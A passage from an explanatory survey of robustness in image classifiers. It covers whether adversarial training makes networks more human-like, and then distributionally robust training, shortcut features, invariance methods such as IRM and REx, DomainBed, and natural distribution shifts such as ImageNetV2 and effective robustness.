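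More robust networks did not reliably resemble people more closely. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognizability of metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of an older network, AlexNet, were about equally robust, but one had much more recognizable metamers. That version filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its internal images.

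Other networks also failed to recognize late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, but recognized more of those from adversarially trained networks. Much of what an ordinary network ignores therefore seems specific to that network, and adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

A network could pass the metamer test without processing images as people do. For example, a system that copied its input would pass perfectly, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

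### Comparisons with human and monkey vision

Earlier research suggested that human vision represents natural video along a straighter path than the raw pixels do. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, looked for the same property in networks. If xₜ is the list of values in a layer for frame t, the change from the previous frame is

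vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁

Curvature is the average angle between successive changes in the values, so it is zero if the values move in a straight line. In most of the adversarially trained image classifiers, the output layer had lower curvature than the pixels. Ordinary classifiers had higher curvature than their adversarially trained counterparts.

This resemblance also depends on how a network became robust and what task it learned. Harrington and colleagues found no such straightening in networks that were robust to blur and other image damage, or in adversarially trained networks that label every pixel instead of the whole image. Straighter paths were associated with steadier, though not necessarily correct, predictions from frame to frame.

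A more direct comparison with the brain gave a negative result. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) used recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of animals, boats, cars and other objects. The recordings came from V4 and IT, two areas of the visual cortex involved in recognizing objects. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, the researchers found the combination of a monkey's neural responses that best separated the two, and used it to score how boat-like or car-like each image was to that monkey. They calculated similar scores from the networks' internal values and measured how well two sets of scores agreed on images within the same category.

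| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks more like one another but no more like the monkeys. The sample is small, about 100 neurons from each of two animals, and Qian and colleagues caution against assuming the result applies to people. Still, the networks' resemblance to one another suggests that adversarial training can lead different architectures to separate classes in a common way that differs from the monkeys'.

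### Images that divide robust networks

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested classification itself. They took four leading adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. To keep the images fairly natural, they searched through the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. For networks f₁ and f₂ and classes A and B, the search looked for an image x that maximized

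log f₁(A | x) + log f₂(B | x)

This sum is high only if the first network gives class A a high probability and the second does the same for class B. The researchers collected three images for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, for a total of 1,008 images. For each image, ten people from a group of sixty then chose between the two classes.

| Comparison | Agreement |
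|---|---|
| The four networks with individual people, on images made to divide that network from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same networks with individual people, on images made to divide two other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks with individual people, on all the images | 67.3% on average |
| Individual people with one another, on all the images | 81.3% |

On the images used for the first row, the majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' results on these images are close to chance, partly because of the design. The two networks in each pair always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with the person. Each network appears in the same number of pairs, so the average over the four must be 50%, regardless of how much they have in common with people.

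The design does not force each network's agreement with people to 50%. In a simulation where one network matched the average person's preferences, that network agreed with individual choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. The real results therefore show that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others. The search also found many images that people classified consistently and at least one robust network confidently got wrong, but the results don't show how common such images are, since Reznik and colleagues searched for them.

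The 17 other networks are a better guide to how much networks generally agree with people, because the researchers did not use them to make or choose the images. Their agreement with people averaged 67.3%, a little over halfway from chance to the 81.3% agreement between people, and even the highest was well below that, at 73.2%. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people more than the others did, but with so few networks, the comparison could have missed a weak relationship.

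These images may still be unusually hard for robust networks, since they were chosen so that similarly trained networks would classify them differently. The experiment also included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the classifiers closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When a robust network and an ordinary one classified an image differently in that experiment, people usually agreed with the robust one. So adversarial training could improve networks' agreement with people and still leave a large gap between them.

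### Networks that ignore too much

A network shows *excessive invariance* when its output stays the same despite changes to an image that alter its true class. Most research on adversarial examples concerns the opposite error, in which the output changes in response to differences that people ignore. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that ordinary networks are also excessively invariant. They replaced the visible content of one image with that of another without changing any of an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 output probabilities. They attribute this partly to the usual training loss, which does not encourage the use of every feature of an object once a few are enough to predict its label.

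Adversarial training can make the problem worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an invariance-based adversarial example by three conditions, where O(x) is the class that people see:

f(x + r) = f(x), O(x + r) ≠ O(x) and ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class people see in an image. If a network gives the same answer throughout a ball centered on that image with a radius larger than ε*, it must misclassify some image in the ball. If the radius is smaller, larger perturbations that don't matter to people may still change the network's answer. No single radius avoids both errors, because pixel distance doesn't match what people notice. In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of length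 19 in ℓ₂, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

Designing a measure of distance that always places images of the same class closer to one another than to images of other classes is as hard as solving the classification problem. With such a measure, a program could classify any new image by finding its nearest labelled example.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the error on MNIST with a network mathematically proven to be robust. For at least 87% of test images, changing each pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not make its answer differ from the original label. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original label still applied after the change. The researchers altered digits within this limit, automatically and by hand, and asked 40 people to read the results. On 100 automatically altered digits, the network's answers matched the original labels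 96% of the time but matched what people saw only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, its answers matched what people saw 12% of the time.

A network can learn this behaviour without losing accuracy on ordinary test images because MNIST contains only neat, centred digits. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even after large perturbations, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

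The budgets in this experiment were much larger than those usually used for photographs. Excessive invariance should be less common with smaller budgets, though it can still occur. Adversarial training can also reduce it inside a network while increasing it in the final label. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that they could approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's internal values. The final label discards most of that information, so two images with different internal values can still receive the same label.

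### Class boundaries beyond the ball

If a network is robust at a photograph, it assigns the same class to every image within a distance ε of that photograph. The usual ε for ImageNet allows each colour value to change by at most 1.6% of its range. Even within this limit, the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used to make their images withstood AutoAttack on only 42% to 62% of test photographs. Robustness also implies agreement with people only if people see the same class in all the images within ε.

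Outside these balls, the adversarial loss does not directly constrain the network's outputs, so inductive bias determines where the decision boundaries go. Two networks can therefore have the same robust accuracy and classify the remaining images quite differently. This is how Reznik and colleagues could find so many confident disagreements.

Adversarial training nevertheless affects a network's behaviour far from photographs. A network's metamers begin as noise and can end up looking quite unlike the original image, yet people recognize them more often when the network was adversarially trained. This benefit does not reliably grow with robustness, so robust accuracy is a poor measure of it. To find out whether a network's distant decision boundaries match people's, researchers have to show people images from outside the perturbation balls.

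Reznik and colleagues suggest training networks both to tell classes apart and to model what images of each class look like, because this could guide their answers where the adversarial loss does not. Such classifiers predicted human judgements better than ordinary classifiers did on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it is not yet known whether they would on ImageNet.

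## Distributionally robust training and shortcut features

If most training photographs of cows show green fields, a network may learn to use the grass and then misclassify a cow on a beach. Adversarial training does not directly address this, because it trains the network to withstand small changes to each photograph, and replacing a field with a beach is a large change. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) trains a network for the worst case among several possible distributions, which can include one where cows rarely stand on grass.

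### Three ways to choose the distributions

DRO minimizes the worst expected loss over a set 𝒬 of distributions:

minimize over θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of E[ L(f(x; θ), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from Q

If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary training. Developers usually build a larger set in one of three ways.

- **Reweighting the data:** 𝒬 contains the training examples in other proportions, up to some limit on how much the proportions change. It contains no inputs from outside the training support.
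- **Moving the data:** each example can change, as long as the average cost of the changes stays below a limit ρ. This set can include inputs that the training distribution could not have produced.
- **Mixing known groups:** the developer divides the training data into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and 𝒬 contains every mixture of them.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that a very general set of distributions can make training focus on implausible ones. For example, if training can reweight examples freely, it could put most of the weight on a few mislabelled images. Defining the set by groups limits it to changes that the developer has reason to expect, but the developer has to know what the groups are.

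### From moving data to attacking images

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) showed that DRO leads to a form of adversarial training when examples can move. Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of moving an example from z₀ to z, for instance the squared distance between them. The *Wasserstein distance* W(Q, P) is the lowest average cost of turning the distribution P into Q. Making the cost of changing a label infinite keeps the labels fixed.

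A direct search through all distributions within a distance ρ of P would be impractical. Sinha and colleagues simplify the problem in three steps.

1. They replace the limit ρ with a price γ for each unit of movement, and look for the distribution Q that maximizes E_Q[L] − γ · W(Q, P).
2. The loss and the cost are both averages over examples, so each example can move independently of the others. The problem becomes a separate search around each training example z₀:

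   φ(z₀) = max over z of { L(z; θ) − γ · c(z, z₀) }

3. They find z by gradient ascent and then update the weights to lower the loss at z.

By a duality theorem, the worst expected loss within a distance ρ equals the minimum of γρ + E[φ(z₀)] over all penalties γ ≥ 0.

The algorithm alternates between attacking images and updating weights, like the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Their method lets every image move by up to ε. This algorithm instead penalizes distance, so images move further where the loss rises more steeply. If the loss near an image has gradient g and the penalty is γ times the squared distance, the best move is approximately g/(2γ).

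The penalty also makes a guarantee possible. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the expression in step 2 has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. Sinha and colleagues use this to calculate an upper limit on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD may miss the worst perturbation. The guarantee covers only small to moderate shifts, and it doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because the bends in the ReLU function make the loss non-smooth.

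Bai, He and colleagues (2023) explain in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that DRO has exactly the same objective as the training of Mądry and colleagues if the limit applies to the largest move instead of the average. A limit on the average allows a stronger attack. Suppose two images are 0.1 and 0.6 away from the nearest decision boundary. An attack that can move each image by up to 0.5 can change the answer only for the closer one. An attack that can move them by up to 0.5 on average can change both answers, because the moves it needs average 0.35.

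Neither version helps much with the cow on the beach, since replacing a whole background changes too many pixels. That shift is easier to describe with groups.

### Average accuracy and the worst group

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. In 950 of them, the bird appears on its expected background, and in the other 50 it doesn't. One classifier uses only the background, and another uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in both groups.

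| | Background classifier | Bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 950 birds on the expected background | 100% | 90% |
| 50 birds on the other background | 0% | 90% |
| All 1,000 pictures | 95% | 90% |
| Worst group | 0% | 90% |

Ordinary training favours the background classifier, because its average error is 5%, compared with 10% for the bird classifier. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, so it favours the bird classifier. It doesn't have to check every mixture of the two groups, because a mixture's average loss can't exceed the loss of its worse group.

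The background classifier is more accurate when more than 90% of birds appear on the expected background. It is therefore the better choice for data just like the training data, and no test on such data would reveal a problem.

### Training on the worst group

The worst group can change during training, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group g a weight q_g and adjust the weights continually. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

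1. Pick a group g and an example from it, and calculate the loss L.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η · L), where η is a small constant.
3. Rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the example, with a step size proportional to q_g.

For example, suppose two groups start with equal weights and η = 0.1. If the loss stays at 2.0 in one group and 0.1 in the other, the group with the higher loss has 87% of the total weight after ten examples from each. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

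Sagawa and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. About 95% of the 4,795 training images show a bird on its expected background, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images. They trained a ResNet-50 under three setups: the usual settings, a much stronger penalty on large weights, and *early stopping*, which ends training before the network fits all the data.

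| Training | Average test accuracy | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual settings | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 97.4% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 93.2% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

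With the usual settings, both networks classified every training image correctly. The loss was close to zero in every group, so group DRO had almost nothing to improve. It still helped somewhat on Waterbirds, but on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. The networks had fitted the few unusual training images without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

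Strong regularization, such as a strong penalty or early stopping, keeps the network from fitting all the training data, so it has to lose accuracy on some of it. Ordinary training loses accuracy on the small groups, which hardly affect the average, while group DRO protects them. Regularization therefore lowered accuracy on the smallest groups under ordinary training and greatly raised it under group DRO.

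Even with a strong penalty, small groups have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To account for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. In Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 images as for the largest group, which has 3,498. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

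A simpler method is to sample every group equally often. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned all the methods the same way, equal sampling reached 88.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. But on the sentence pairs of MNLI, it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training (66.4%) and far below group DRO (77.7%). Equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, even if some groups are harder to learn.

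### Why networks learn shortcuts

In the example, training favors the background classifier because the bird classifier makes more mistakes. But networks also use shortcut features even when the intended feature predicts the label perfectly.

*Simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple functions, is one explanation. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. One piece is enough if all positive examples have high values and all negative ones have low values. If the classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

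In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 complex, five-band features, each of which determined the label by itself. After training, they shuffled feature values between examples to remove any connection with the label. Shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect on the networks' predictions, whereas shuffling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. When the training data lacked the simple feature, networks learned to use the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

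The result was similar for images with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a car or truck below. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not rely on the digit. This also made the networks easy to attack, since an attacker had to change only the digit. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks made them use the complex features.

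Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones are more accurate. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex one could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined this bias for networks with one hidden layer.

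Networks also use shortcuts that are less reliable than the intended feature and no simpler, so simplicity bias can't be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on tasks where the intended feature is easy to use and always right. They found two other causes, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

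The geometric skew comes from the size of the weights. Given enough time, gradient descent on such a task approaches the classifier with the smallest weights that scores every training example at least 1 on the correct side. In collections of real images, separating more examples takes larger weights. A classifier that uses only the intended feature needs weights large enough to separate all the examples. A classifier that also uses the background for the majority can have smaller weights, because it needs the intended feature mainly for the few exceptions.

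Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the shortcut has the value +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r = 0.01, w is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the score of a typical example by at least 1.6, so an example with a score of 1 is misclassified. If the exceptions need weights as large as the whole dataset does, r is 1 and the classifier ignores the shortcut.

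The statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first update changes the shortcut's weight in proportion to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. For p = 0.95 this is 0.9, compared with 1 for a feature that always agrees. As the loss falls, the updates shrink, and the shortcut's influence relative to the intended feature's fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time.

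To isolate the statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on a balanced set of images and on the same set with the majority images duplicated until they outnumbered the minority images ten to one. Duplicating images does not change which weights separate the data, but the networks trained with the duplicates relied more on the shortcut.

This helps explain why equal sampling does not fully solve the problem. It removes the statistical skew by setting p to one half, but leaves the geometric skew because it adds no new examples of birds on unexpected backgrounds.

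### Features that a network represents but hardly uses

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land might have learned little about birds, or it might have learned about them but given the background more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird.

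| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks could recognize birds almost equally well in all three cases, but they differed in how much the background affected the answer. A network's score for a complete picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a misleading background could outweigh a correctly recognized bird.

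This suggested a remedy that takes little compute. The last layer of a classifier computes weighted sums of the features from the layer below. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rest of the network and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Across four image and text benchmarks, the method did better than group DRO's published results on two and worse on the other two.

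The Waterbirds networks had already learned about many objects from ImageNet, which may be why they represented birds so well. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit on top matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could predict the label from the lower half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone.

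When the digit always matched, the original networks got every image in the worst group wrong. With a new last layer, the networks could classify images accurately from the lower half if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that a network's answers can depend entirely on the simple feature, but the internal layers often represent the other feature anyway.

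An error on an unusual image is therefore evidence of how the network weighs its features, but not that it failed to learn the intended feature. However, a feature that researchers can read from a network's internal values may not affect its answers. The new last layer is also trained on a dataset in which the shortcut no longer works, which gives it information that the original network never had.

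Image classifiers often rely on texture more than people do, and retraining just the last layer only partly changes this. When an object's shape suggested one class and its texture another, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

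Kirichenko and colleagues describe two later results that support their approach. Izmailov and colleagues found that features from ordinary training were about as useful as those from specialized methods such as group DRO. Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer on held-back training examples, giving more weight to those the network had predicted poorly. Their method didn't require a dataset with equal groups, which reduced the need for group labels.

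### Patterns that hold in every environment

Group DRO requires the developer to name the shortcut in advance. Invariance methods are meant to find it by comparing *environments*, such as photographs from different countries. If cows appear on grass in 80% of pictures from one country and 90% from another, the connection between cows and grass is unstable and may fail elsewhere.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with three variables:

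X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁, a cause of Y, and X₂, an effect of Y. In an environment with σ² = 10, the best linear prediction is about 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂, and with σ² = 20 it is about 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂. The weights differ because the link between X₂ and Y depends on the environment. If the prediction uses only X₁, the best weight is 1 in both environments. This prediction is less accurate in training, but it still works if something changes X₂ without changing Y.

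Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for an internal representation of the data on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. In practice, developers add a penalty to the training loss. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, they minimize

Σ R_e(f) + λ · Σ ( slope of R_e(w · f) at w = 1 )²

Here w multiplies all the network's outputs. If a slightly larger or smaller w would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to w is not zero, so the classifier is not optimal for that environment.

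Risk extrapolation (REx) is a related method that penalizes differences in loss between environments. Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, shows why this might help. In the test, as *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes it, a network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but 25% of the labels are wrong. Each digit is also red or green, and the colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

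| | Classifier that uses colour | Classifier that uses shape |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the two training environments | 20% and 10% | 25% and 25% |
| Average training error | 15% | 25% |
| Worst training error | 20% | 25% |
| Difference between environments | 10 points | 0 points |
| Error in the test environment | 90% | 25% |

Ordinary training favours colour, and so does group DRO with the two environments as its groups, because even the higher of the two environments' training errors is lower for colour than for shape. A strong enough penalty on the difference between the two errors favours shape.

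*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also presents REx as DRO with negative weights. Ordinary mixtures of the two environments have weights between 0 and 1. With weights of 2 and −1, the colour classifier's error is 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, while the shape classifier's remains 25%. These weights correspond to an environment in which the colour is wrong 30% of the time, continuing the trend from 10% to 20% across the two training environments.

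### When invariance methods fail

A predictor with equal losses across environments is not always the right one. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example with three variables, predicting Y from X₁ gives an average squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while using X₂ as the prediction gives an error of 1 in both. REx would therefore favour X₂, which is the shortcut. "Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation" acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish high loss due to a poor fit from high loss due to noisy data. IRM handles this example correctly because the best weight for X₂ alone differs slightly between the environments (0.95 and 0.98).

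But IRM can also fail. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines a task with two binary features. The stable feature is wrong 10% of the time in both training environments, while the other feature is wrong 20% of the time in the first environment and 25% in the second. The practical form of IRM can find a worse predictor than ordinary training does, even though the stable feature is also the more accurate one. Its penalty tests only whether rescaling the outputs would help, which is a weaker condition than the original principle.

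IRM can also fail to help on tasks that seem to suit it. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied Arjovsky and colleagues' code to another set of coloured digits and tried two ways of dividing the data into environments. IRM did no better than ordinary training in either case, while removing the colour from the images worked perfectly.

### DomainBed

Researchers had tested such methods with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. To compare the methods fairly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). It had seven image collections, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They used nine methods to train a total of 45,900 networks on all but one environment, then tested them on the remaining one.

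The choice of settings, such as penalty strength, was important. Developers normally choose the settings that perform best on held-out data, but here they have no data from the new environment. The table compares settings chosen using held-out data from the training environments with settings chosen using data from the test environment, which developers would not have in practice.

| Method | Average of seven collections, settings chosen on training environments | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training environments | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on test environment |
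|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

CORAL, which makes the internal features of different environments statistically similar, had the best average accuracy, but it beat ordinary training by only 0.2 points. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. IRM did much better on Colored MNIST when they chose its settings using the test environment. They couldn't have identified these settings using data from the training environments, because a network that uses colour is more accurate there.

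The averages also hide how badly the methods fail when the shortcut reverses. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists the Colored MNIST results separately for each environment. In the environment where colour usually points to the wrong label, ordinary training, group DRO, IRM and REx were all between 20% and 22% accurate, far worse than guessing. The paper's own method reached 59.9%.

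Ordinary training did well in DomainBed partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier studies and varied the training images by cropping them and changing their colours. They point out that other methods might also improve under better conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues take the result as a sign that nobody had yet found a much better method, rather than as a defence of ordinary training.

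Later papers try to explain the disappointing results. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the added penalties make networks fit the training data less well, which cancels out any benefit. It proposes minimizing the penalty only among networks with the lowest possible training loss. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) attributes the uneven results to differences in how complex a function each method allows.

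### Shortcuts from mixing data sources

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a recent comparison, extends this kind of test to text. It studies *provenance shift*, in which the relation between a text's source and its label changes after training. For example, one hospital might contribute clinical notes mainly from patients with suspected drug problems, while another contributes notes from all its patients. A network can learn to treat the first hospital's abbreviations as a sign of drug abuse. If that hospital later sends notes from all its patients, the network will predict drug abuse too often.

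Tan and colleagues control the strength of this shortcut by changing how many notes of each kind they take from each source. They measure it by the ratio

α = p(label present | source A) / p(label present | source B)

If 40% of the notes from A mention drug abuse and 10% of those from B do, α is 4. A large difference between α in training and in testing means a large shift. The toolkit includes 19 methods, among them group DRO, IRM and last-layer retraining. It also includes datasets of clinical notes, online comments and sentence pairs.

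Ordinary training was vulnerable to these shifts, and choosing settings with data from the test distribution did not fix this. Removing the correlation between source and label from the training data, so that α is 1, remained a strong baseline against the more elaborate methods. Developers need to know the source of every training text to do this, but the network can later classify new texts without source labels.

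## Natural shifts in images and the role of training data

Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and DeconDTN-Toolkit test networks on shifts that researchers designed. New photographs can also differ from the training images in ways nobody planned, and classifiers often lose accuracy on them.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so the models might have become too closely adapted to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by repeating the process that had produced the original test set. They collected Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals and showed them in grids of 48 to online workers, who selected the images that contained a given object. After removing wrong labels by hand, they had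 a new test set of 10,000 images, known as ImageNetV2.

Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. If models had adapted to the old images, the later ones, which had gone through more rounds of tuning, should have improved less on the new images than on the old. In fact they improved slightly more, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. In percentage points, the results closely followed the line

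new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Chance could explain only about a one-point difference. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images came from a slightly different distribution, despite their efforts to match the old one. They suspected small differences in how people had selected the images, so they built three versions of the test set to see how much this could matter. The versions differed in selection frequency, the share of workers who picked an image as an example of its class.

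| How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected each image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected images | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions came from the same pool of photographs and had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points. Selection frequency can't fully explain the original drop, because workers selected the matched images about as often as the old ones (73% and 71%). Something else made the new images harder for networks but not for people, who are about equally accurate on both sets.

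### Effective robustness

Drops in accuracy are hard to compare between models that start at different accuracies. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points instead of 5.

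They therefore compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β is a curve fitted to models trained in the usual way. If the shifted scores in the example came from ImageNetV2, the line above would predict 68.6% for the first model and 79.7% for the second, so their effective robustness would be +6.4 and −3.7 points.

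Making a model worse can increase its effective robustness. Suppose a model is exactly on the line, with 80% ordinary accuracy and 68.6% shifted accuracy. If it guessed at random on half the images, these scores would fall to about 40% and 34%. The line predicts only 24% shifted accuracy for a model with 40% ordinary accuracy, so its effective robustness would be +10 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the intervention. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

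### 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. They fitted the baseline to 78 ordinary models. The others either used a defence, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, or were trained on much more data.

The researchers distinguished natural shifts, which use unmodified images, from synthetic ones, which alter existing images. The seven natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and video frames. The synthetic ones included 38 kinds of damage, such as blur and simulated fog, as well as changes in artistic style and PGD attacks.

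Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Among the models with a defence or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image damage and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Robustness to some kinds of damage, such as blur, was a better predictor. But training on blurred images did not give models substantial effective robustness on new datasets, so the correlation was probably not causal.

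Adversarial training had mixed results on video. ImageNet-Vid-Robust tests a model on the hardest frame among those within ten frames of a chosen one, all of which look similar to people. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they lost less accuracy on the hardest frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But their ordinary accuracy was lower, and among ResNet-50 models, adversarial training reduced accuracy on the hardest frames by 8.5 points on average. On a second video dataset, average effective robustness was 4.9 points, and the corresponding loss of accuracy among ResNet-50 models was 0.7 points.

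One exception was an adversarially trained model that had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. In the four tests on new datasets, a network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. EfficientNet-L2, a network trained on 300 million images collected by Google, had 1.1 points, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection had −0.2.

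The number of training images does not seem to affect effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, both ordinary and shifted accuracy fell, but effective robustness stayed the same. Reducing the number of classes did not change it either. However, they only made ImageNet smaller and did not add new kinds of images.

### Why accuracies fall on a line

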